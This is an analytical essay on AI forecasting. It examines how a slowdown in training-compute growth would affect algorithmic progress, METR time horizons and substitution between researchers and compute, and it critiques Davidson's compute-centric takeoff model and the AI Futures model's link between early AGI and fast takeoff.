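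The table repeats the calculation for a slowdown in training compute growth from the current 5-fold to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing. For algorithmic progress, it uses Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold for Epoch AI, the low end of his range at 2-fold, and the 3-fold rate used by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Compute growth a year | Algorithmic growth a year | Years to 1,000-fold, no slowdown | Slowdown, algorithms unaffected | Slowdown, algorithms slow in proportion |
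|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, falling to 2-fold (illustrative) | 3-fold | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 5-fold, falling to 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 5-fold, falling to 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 5-fold, falling to 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The link between compute growth and algorithmic progress matters most when algorithms improve fast. If they improve 10-fold a year, slower compute growth delays the forecast date of transformative AI by about five months when algorithmic progress is unaffected. The link adds nearly another year to that delay. It also widens the range of forecast dates, because fast algorithmic progress offsets slow compute growth less often.

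### Methods that pay off only at scale

Ho et al. (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson et al. (2025) tried to account for that figure with experiments. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

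Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, which is tiny by current standards. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a low standard of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A later correction to how developers balance model size against training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with a small, fixed budget, the gain over the same period could be only about 20-fold.

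On this account, much of what looks like a stream of new ideas is one idea from 2017, the Transformer, becoming more useful as compute budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger Transformers, with no change to the algorithm, appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against earlier Transformers. The 63 percent assumes that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the advantage grows roughly as the cube root of compute. If budgets only doubled each year, the apparent gain would fall to about 27 percent.

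Part of the correlation therefore comes from overlapping definitions. A forecaster might use recent Transformers to estimate how much each extra unit of compute improves ability, and then add a rate of algorithmic progress measured against older designs. That would count the Transformer's advantage at scale twice.

The main weakness is that the trend has to hold across five orders of magnitude, from the LSTM experiments, which used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, to the 2023 budget of about 10²². When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' scaling slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. But they did not run experiments on data quality, and their analysis stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Ho objected in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without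 much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale. The benchmark data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) include too few starting models at different compute scales to settle the matter. The evidence for scale dependence is fairly good for one historic change of design but weak for the methods that drive progress now.

### Time horizons under a slowdown

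Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the link that runs through experiments. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes half the time. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency A improves according to an equation that economists use for research in general:

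dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ determines how much extra compute speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

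Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore halves the rate of algorithmic progress, after an adjustment that Whitfill and colleagues expect to take months. If the growth rate of training compute also halves, so do the growth rates of effective compute and the time horizon.

The last step requires the horizon to be a power of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95 percent after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. This supports the assumed link between compute and horizon, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which the forecast also requires.

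They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The fitted lines also flattened slightly at the top. If that reflects a real loss of returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

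The exact halving follows from treating experimental compute as the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff as a second input, growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They gave staff two thirds of the weight in research, while the source they cite for this weighting, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), gives two thirds to compute. Swapping the weights changes the result by only a few percentage points.

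Progress since then has not stayed proportional to growth in training compute. The horizon doubled every seven months in the data behind the model, but METR's latest figure of 27 hours implies a doubling roughly every four months since March 2025. Epoch AI's capability index has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, up from 6. Yet Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year. Something other than training compute must have sped up, perhaps reasoning methods, data or the compute spent on experiments. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach month-long tasks in late 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown could still delay later milestones, but the dates in the forecast are probably too late.

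### Why past data fit several explanations

Compute, staff and efficiency have all grown steadily for years. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that since late 2022, OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of language models 3-fold. Because all three have grown steadily at the same time, past data can't show which input caused the progress, a difficulty economists call an identification problem.

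The next table gives four explanations that fit these figures equally well, and the algorithmic growth each implies if compute growth falls to 2-fold. The last column assumes that staff growth, measured in logarithms, also halves. "Time alone" could mean, for example, that ideas arrive from universities at a steady rate whatever the labs do.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Growth in the past | Compute slows, hiring does not | Both slow |
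|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Staff alone | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Compute (two thirds) and staff (one third) | 3.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Compute alone | 3.0-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

Comparing labs in the same year does not solve the problem, because labs differ greatly in efficiency as well as in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' own techniques change the compute needed for a given ability by up to 61-fold, while progress shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the study period. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in that time.

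Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs decide how much to scale up after seeing how good their algorithms are. If labs with better algorithms also train on more data, a statistical model will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to data and understate algorithmic progress. If they train on less data because they need less to compete, the model will overstate it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent when the correlation between hidden algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and at 93 percent when it was −0.5.

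Whitfill thinks the estimates of algorithmic progress could be too low or too high, but found a hint that they are too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent that relates training data to model error is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis of published models gave 0.04. If the gap is taken at face value, the analysis overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, and 3-fold a year would shrink to about 13 percent a year. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The ninefold figure is best treated as a sign of how fragile these estimates are.

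Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, but few organisations could run these at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Can researchers stand in for compute?

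If compute becomes scarce, a lab could try to maintain progress by hiring more people to design better experiments. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, σ. A cost-minimising lab raises its compute per researcher by σ percent when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes and enough research labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and scarce compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

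Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 observations that each covered one firm in one year. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the firms bought far more of it per employee.

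The alternative specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models. It therefore divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. Because those runs have grown so much, the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

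The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments, the key input in their second version, therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit is little evidence that it is right. The assumed ratio also seems inconsistent with the estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

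The exact value of σ matters even below 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers mild complementarity, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold on today's compute. With equal weights on compute and labour, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32-fold at 0.83 and 2-fold at 0.5. Calling compute and labour complements is therefore consistent with either a dramatic acceleration or almost none. At a σ of 1 there is no maximum, but the returns to adding researchers diminish. If compute has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, ten times as many researchers provide only 2.2 times as much research effort.

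### The case that scarcity would redirect research

Algorithms may favour large scale because labs have had ever more compute to use. Cunningham and colleagues argue, without offering data, that nobody has had much incentive to look for methods that work best in small training runs, and that a lasting compute shortage would create that incentive. Academic researchers, who have little compute, already do some of this work. If the argument is right, the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues measured reflects a period of abundant compute and could weaken in a shortage.

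The closest thing to a test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) combined its records with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019 and found an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held fixed. Including better data and better use of it raises this to around 2.2-fold. Algorithms can therefore improve without larger models, though more slowly than the usual 3-fold estimate. If compute stopped growing, a 1,000-fold efficiency gain would take almost 15 years at 1.6-fold a year and nearly 9 years at 2.2-fold. Even these rates may overstate progress without compute growth, because some winning tricks work only at one model size and contestants can borrow ideas that others developed with much more compute.

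Estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher when they measure how quickly developers catch up to existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of existing models. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Someone had to train the larger model first, so this kind of saving does little to advance the frontier when compute is scarce.

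AI labour is a more promising substitute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks AI coding is a better use of some of its chips than more experiments. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think that is probably too high.

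Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how useful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. A 4-fold productivity gain over the 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026 averages only 9 percent per point, which is below that threshold, although the effect of each point seems to be growing. The threshold depends on the assumption that algorithms improve 3-fold a year. Using Ho's 10-fold rate and changing nothing else lowers it to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent gain exceeds. This change may be too generous, because research effort has probably grown faster as well, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well.

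The most direct evidence on AI labour is less encouraging. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and its returns diminished much less. This evidence covers one task, the agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models could do better. Replacing experiments with AI labour would make algorithmic progress depend less on experimental compute, but the AI systems doing that labour also need chips, so a general chip shortage would still limit how many of them a lab could run.

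### How the cause of the slowdown changes the link

Whitfill and colleagues note that compute and staff growth would plausibly slow together, because the same investment drives both. According to Cunningham and colleagues, labs' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. If investors lost confidence, labs would buy fewer chips, run fewer experiments and hire fewer people at the same time.

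A physical or political limit on compute would be different because labs would still have money they could spend on researchers or data. Local opposition, for example, restricts where labs can put chips. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

In the illustrative example, compute growth again falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, algorithms had been improving 3-fold a year, and compute has two thirds of the weight in research. If a loss of investment also halves the growth of staff, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes the full 5.6 years. It takes 5.0 years if staff keep growing 2.3-fold a year, and 4.5 years if labs use the spare money to raise staff growth to 4-fold. The weights are uncertain, and stronger complementarity between compute and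 staff would reduce the benefit of hiring. But a forecaster who estimates the correlation between compute and algorithmic progress from the boom years, when money was driving up compute and staff together, will probably overstate it for a slowdown that starts with a shortage of electricity.

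## Davidson's takeoff model, in which easier AGI means faster takeoff

The amount of compute AGI requires affects how long a compute slowdown would delay it, and may also affect takeoff speed. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reported a "strong relationship" between how easy AGI is to develop and how fast takeoff is, with easier AGI meaning faster takeoff. The finding comes from the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built at Open Philanthropy by extending Ajeya Cotra's brain-based forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute AGI requires and added the effect of AI automating AI research.

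### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Takeoff in this model runs from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year. "Automate" also requires enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does the task. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Bostrom defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, which begins roughly where Davidson's takeoff ends. Davidson expects that later period to last less than a year.

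The model starts from the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median estimate is 10³⁶ operations, but it is uncertain by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The next input is the effective compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

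The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would put the gap at about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two orders of magnitude. The gap would exceed five if a fifth of tasks needed training only on work that takes seconds and the rest needed training on work that takes months. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited review, objects that several of these figures are lower bounds, so averaging them probably underestimates the gap.

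How long it takes to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the product of three quantities, so their growth rates add up:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of compute per dollar + growth of spending

Software here means algorithmic efficiency, and spending means what a developer pays for the compute in the largest training run. Spending can rise because the world buys more AI chips or because one training run uses a larger share of them. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks, and that the share would then triple every year until it reached a cap. Effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (5-fold) while the share was rising, and by 0.4 (2.5-fold) afterwards. At those rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years.

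Automation speeds this up. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and do twice as much of it. The automated half can grow by far more, because developers can run many more AI workers than there were people. When AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³, so automating half of them speeds up research 2- to 8-fold. The upper limit depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold up the rest, which Davidson could only guess. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, and a growing economy pays for more chips, so AI can soon automate more tasks. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without this feedback and 5 years with it. (The 12 years include bottlenecks that the simpler eight-year estimate leaves out.)

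### The 2023 results

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. Davidson reports results for two distributions of the AGI requirement, one with a much lower median. The dates are outdated, but comparing the two sets of results shows how the requirement affects takeoff.

| Median AGI requirement (operations, with 2020 algorithms) | Median year of full automation | Median takeoff | 10th to 90th percentile of takeoff |
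|---|---|---|---|
| About 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| About 10³¹ | 2034 | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

The takeoff figures count only the runs that reach full automation before 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, reports a different set of runs, with medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff.

Making AGI about 100,000 times easier brings it forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40 percent. But its length still varies 12-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so easy AGI does not guarantee a fast takeoff. Davidson's summary shows the relationship as a scatter plot but gives no correlation coefficient. The reviewer asked for the coefficients between takeoff speed and each input across all simulations, which would have shown how strong the relationship is.

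Davidson's personal forecast kept the median at three years but widened the range to between about four months and 20 years, to allow for delays that the model leaves out and for sudden jumps in ability. He gave about a 6 percent chance to a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could make takeoff fast even if AGI were hard to develop, which would weaken the link between easier AGI and faster takeoff.

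### Why easier AGI shortens takeoff

One reason is that the gap can't be larger than the distance from current AI to AGI. AI in 2023 was well short of doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, so the start of takeoff had to lie between that AI and AGI. Davidson thought even 10²⁷ effective operations, a 300-fold increase on the best AI of the time, would not be enough to start takeoff. If AGI requires 10³⁶ operations, the gap must then be less than nine orders of magnitude. If AGI requires only 10³⁰, the gap must be less than three, which rules out his best guess of four.

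The link between easier AGI and faster takeoff is partly a matter of definition. The model puts all tasks on one scale of difficulty and defines the start of takeoff as a point below AGI on that scale, where AI can automate 20 percent of tasks. The link also depends on the observation that AI had not yet reached that point. Until AI reaches it, the gap between the start of takeoff and AGI can be no larger than the distance from current AI to AGI, so a nearby AGI means a small gap. After that, the remaining distance to AGI limits only the part of the gap that AI has yet to cross.

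The other reason is a real-world link involving chips. If AGI is easy, takeoff starts early, while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. A developer can then scale up quickly by taking a larger share, without waiting for new chip factories. If AGI is hard, developers will have used up most of that room for growth before takeoff starts. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that only 10- to 100-fold would be left by 2030.

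The table combines the two effects, using his growth rates of 0.7 and 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and ignoring automation.

| Gap in effective compute | Share of chips can't rise | Share can rise 10-fold | Share can rise 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 10,000-fold | 10.0 years | 7.5 years | 5.7 years |

A rising share helps most when the gap is small, because it can close much of the gap before reaching its cap. If the share can rise 10-fold, shrinking the gap from four orders of magnitude to two cuts takeoff by more than half, from 7.5 years to 2.9.

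The largest training run's share of the world's AI compute can probably still grow. Davidson expected it to end up at about 10 percent. The earlier estimates of OpenAI's share of that compute, and of how little of OpenAI's compute goes into final training runs, put its largest run at around 1 percent. If those proportions still hold, the share could grow roughly 10-fold before reaching Davidson's figure.

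### Excluding impossible combinations

Some random draws in the simulation imply that AI at the time was far more useful than it really was. Davidson rejected any draw in which AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, then redrew every input except the AGI requirement. Because a low requirement is incompatible with a wide gap, this lowered the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 orders of magnitude, or from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, and shortened takeoff from about five years to four. Most of the further drop to the final median of three years comes from allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

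Rejecting impossible draws creates a correlation even if the inputs start out independent. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be three, five or seven orders of magnitude away, and the gap is equally likely to be two, four or six. The gap has to be two if AGI is three away, can be two or four if AGI is five away, and can be any of the three if AGI is seven away. Redrawing only the gap until it fits lowers the average gap from four to three and produces a correlation of about 0.6 between the gap and the distance to AGI.

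Redrawing both inputs would be just as logical. In the example, the average gap would then fall only to 3.3, and the average distance to AGI would rise from 5 to 5.7. Davidson kept the requirement fixed because Cotra's distribution already allowed for the fact that AGI did not seem close, and he didn't want to count that evidence twice. But his best case for a slow takeoff included the opposite inference, that a wide gap is evidence of a high AGI requirement. Someone who is confident that the gap is wide can therefore accept the link and conclude that AGI is far away, not that takeoff will be fast.

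### The correlations that went in as assumptions

Davidson also correlated some of the inputs before drawing them. Users of the published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, can set rank correlations between groups of inputs, according to its documentation. A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow the same order, regardless of how far apart the values are.

Davidson lists three correlations as the most important. The growth rates of investment in different areas of AI are strongly correlated, because if investment in chip research grows quickly, investment in software research probably will too. The AGI requirement and the gap have a medium correlation. For example, if AGI needs a lot of compute to train on long tasks, far less may still be enough for AI that can do a fifth of tasks, which makes the gap wide. A low AGI requirement also has a medium correlation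 with fast growth in investment, because spending is easier to multiply from a lower base.

A low AGI requirement therefore tends to come with a narrow gap and fast-growing investment, both of which shorten takeoff. Part of the strong relationship in the results was thus assumed in the simulation's inputs, so the scatter plot is not independent evidence for it. Davidson's reasons for the correlations are sensible, but their sizes are guesses, and he suspected that he had made them too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. But his sampling never went beyond the conservative and aggressive values he had chosen for each input, which would understate the extremes. A run with all the rank correlations set to zero would show how much of the relationship comes from the structure of the model.

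The full *Takeoff speeds report* links takeoff speed to two quantities that are not inputs to the model. A fast takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread, so it will tend to concentrate AI development in fewer important labs. It also leaves less time for alignment research on systems that resemble dangerous AI but are not yet dangerous. If easy AGI does lead to fast takeoff, it will probably also lead to more concentration and less of this research. The report argues only for the direction of these effects, all else equal, and does not estimate their size.

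### Faster growth and the updated forecast

Compute and algorithms have since grown much faster than the model assumed. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision from early 2025, compares the original model, in which effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, with Epoch AI's data, in which it grows about 12-fold. The central estimates given earlier for compute and algorithms imply 50-fold annual growth. Even if AI doesn't speed up research, a 10,000-fold gap that takes 10 years to cross at 2.5-fold growth takes 3.7 years at 12-fold and 2.4 years at 50-fold. Fast growth therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and shortens takeoff, just as a low AGI requirement does.

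The revision also cut the AGI requirement, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². It started from an estimate that AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then added the distance from there to full automation. That estimate is the weakest part of the revision, which gives a range of 1 to 10 percent and concedes that the figure is hard to ground in data. The two changes have similar effects on the forecast:

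| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original best guess | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower AGI requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

*Takeoff speeds update* gives a mean date of 2030 across its scenarios. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation by the end of 2026, which now looks impossible. In the central scenario, AI can automate 20 percent of AI research by the end of 2026 and all of it by the end of 2028, so that stage of takeoff lasts about two years.

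The 20 percent figure looks reasonable so far. By Davidson's formula, the 4-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported implies that AI does 37 to 75 percent of the tasks, and even a 2-fold gain would imply at least 21 percent. This check is rough because it relies on the impressions of one company's staff and on a formula with a guessed exponent.

The reviewer questioned the more basic assumption that compute and algorithmic efficiency simply multiply. The reviewer extrapolated that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would be about 150 times larger at 10³⁶ operations than at 10²⁴. If future methods also work better at scale, algorithms will help more if AGI is harder to build. The AGI requirement would then have less influence on both the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff.

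### A wider gap can bring AGI earlier or later

The gap can have the opposite effect to the other inputs. If the AGI requirement is fixed, a wider gap means that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. AGI also arrives earlier, but by less than the start of takeoff does, so takeoff lasts longer. In the original model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years. The reviewer found this counter-intuitive and recommended a reminder wherever it comes up.

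Fixing the requirement for the first 20 percent of tasks instead reverses the effect on the date. A wider gap then makes AGI harder, so AGI arrives later and takeoff is longer. *Takeoff speeds update* uses the gap this way because it measures upwards from what AI could already do. Its conservative scenario widens the distance between 1 and 100 percent automation from six orders of magnitude to eight, and its aggressive scenario narrows it to 4.5.

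| Change | What stays fixed | AGI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AGI requirement | Gap | Earlier | Shorter |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | AGI requirement and gap | Earlier | Shorter |
| Wider gap | AGI requirement | Earlier | Longer |
| Wider gap | Requirement for 20 percent of tasks | Later | Longer |

In Davidson's analysis, the AGI requirement affects takeoff speed more than any other input, and the gap comes second. Early AGI therefore tends to come with fast takeoff across the simulation. But the takeoff a forecaster should expect after moving an AGI date earlier depends on the reason for the change. Evidence that AGI requires less compute than expected is a reason to expect a shorter takeoff, whereas evidence that AI can already do a large share of research, with AGI as hard as ever, is a reason to expect a longer one.

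One critic found that part of the gap's effect comes from a coding shortcut. The model calculates the compute needed to automate 5 or 10 percent of tasks from the size of the gap above 20 percent. With a 10,000-fold gap, AI needs 27 times less compute for 5 percent of tasks than for 20 percent. With a 10-million-fold gap, it needs 316 times less. Assuming that the hardest tasks need more compute therefore also lowers the compute needed for the easiest ones, and investors start ramping up spending about two and a half years sooner. When the critic removed this dependence, takeoff with the wider gap lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

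Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a fair reason to expect some correlation, but not the fixed relationship in the code. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, he expects the real curve to have a different shape, but changing it has only a minor effect on the date of full automation.

More broadly, the critic objects that a wider gap may not bring AGI forward in reality, even if the AGI requirement is fixed. The model produces that result by changing the gap and holding every other input constant, but whatever makes the gap wide may also make AI less helpful in research. For example, if AI easily automates the first fifth of tasks and then runs into bottlenecks, those bottlenecks could also limit how far AI can make up for a shortage of human researchers.

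To test this, the critic widened the gap to 10-million-fold, made AI a poorer substitute for human researchers, and removed an option that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. With the poorer substitution, Davidson's formula limits the speedup from automating half of all research tasks to 3.5-fold, instead of 8-fold. With the AGI requirement unchanged, takeoff became longer and AGI arrived later. This shows that whether slower takeoff goes with later or earlier AGI depends on how closely the gap is correlated with research bottlenecks, a correlation that is not among the three Davidson lists as most important. It doesn't show that slow takeoff and late AGI usually go together, because the critic chose these values to make a point.

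## The AI Futures Model and the link between timelines and takeoff

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a newer model that also links early arrival to fast takeoff. It extends the forecast beyond Davidson's endpoint to superintelligence. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. The group has revised its forecasts several times since, so readers can check whether its timelines and takeoff speeds have moved together.

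### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has three stages, the first of which ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. It forecasts when this AI will arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon to a guess at the horizon that full automation of coding would require. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

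The second stage automates "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. It first becomes top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It then becomes superintelligent, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. Takeoff in this model runs from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

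Once AI has automated coding, a shortage of compute for experiments increasingly limits research, so further acceleration depends mainly on choosing better experiments. The model uses the research equation described earlier for compute slowdowns, in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It also assumes that research taste grows roughly as a power, m, of effective compute. If compute and the number of experiments stay fixed, software efficiency S follows

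growth rate of S ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if m is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. The length of each doubling of AI's boost to research, divided by the length of the doubling before it, is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m give a b of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations b is below 1 and the doublings get faster. The earlier AI 2027 model had a b of about 0.7, which requires m to be about twice β. Only 17 percent of the new simulations have a b that low or lower.

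The same formulas apply in all three stages, so several inputs affect both the date of the Automated Coder and the speed of what follows.

| Input | Before the Automated Coder | From there to a superhuman researcher | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon, and the horizon required | Yes | Mainly through the start date | Mainly through the start date |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Yes | Yes | Yes |
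| How far scarce experimental compute limits research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth in compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How quickly research taste improves | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence | No | No | Yes |

### How strong the link is

To compare early arrival with fast takeoff, the modellers selected the simulations that reach a "superhuman coder" in 2027, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a project would be if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and were each copied 30 times. In 35 percent of these simulations, b is below 0.7, compared with 17 percent of all simulations.

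Learning that a superhuman coder will arrive in 2027 would therefore double the probability of such an aggressive takeoff (0.35/0.17 = 2.1). By Bayes' rule, learning that takeoff will be this aggressive would raise the probability of a superhuman coder in 2027 by the same factor. The likelihood ratio in the strict sense, which multiplies odds instead of probabilities, is 2.6, because the odds rise from 17:83 to 35:65.

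The link is moderate by either measure. Nearly two thirds of the early runs have a less aggressive takeoff than the AI 2027 model. If 5 to 15 percent of all runs reach a superhuman coder in 2027, and both quantities have bell-shaped distributions, a doubling corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the two quantities would share only about 10 to 15 percent of their variance.

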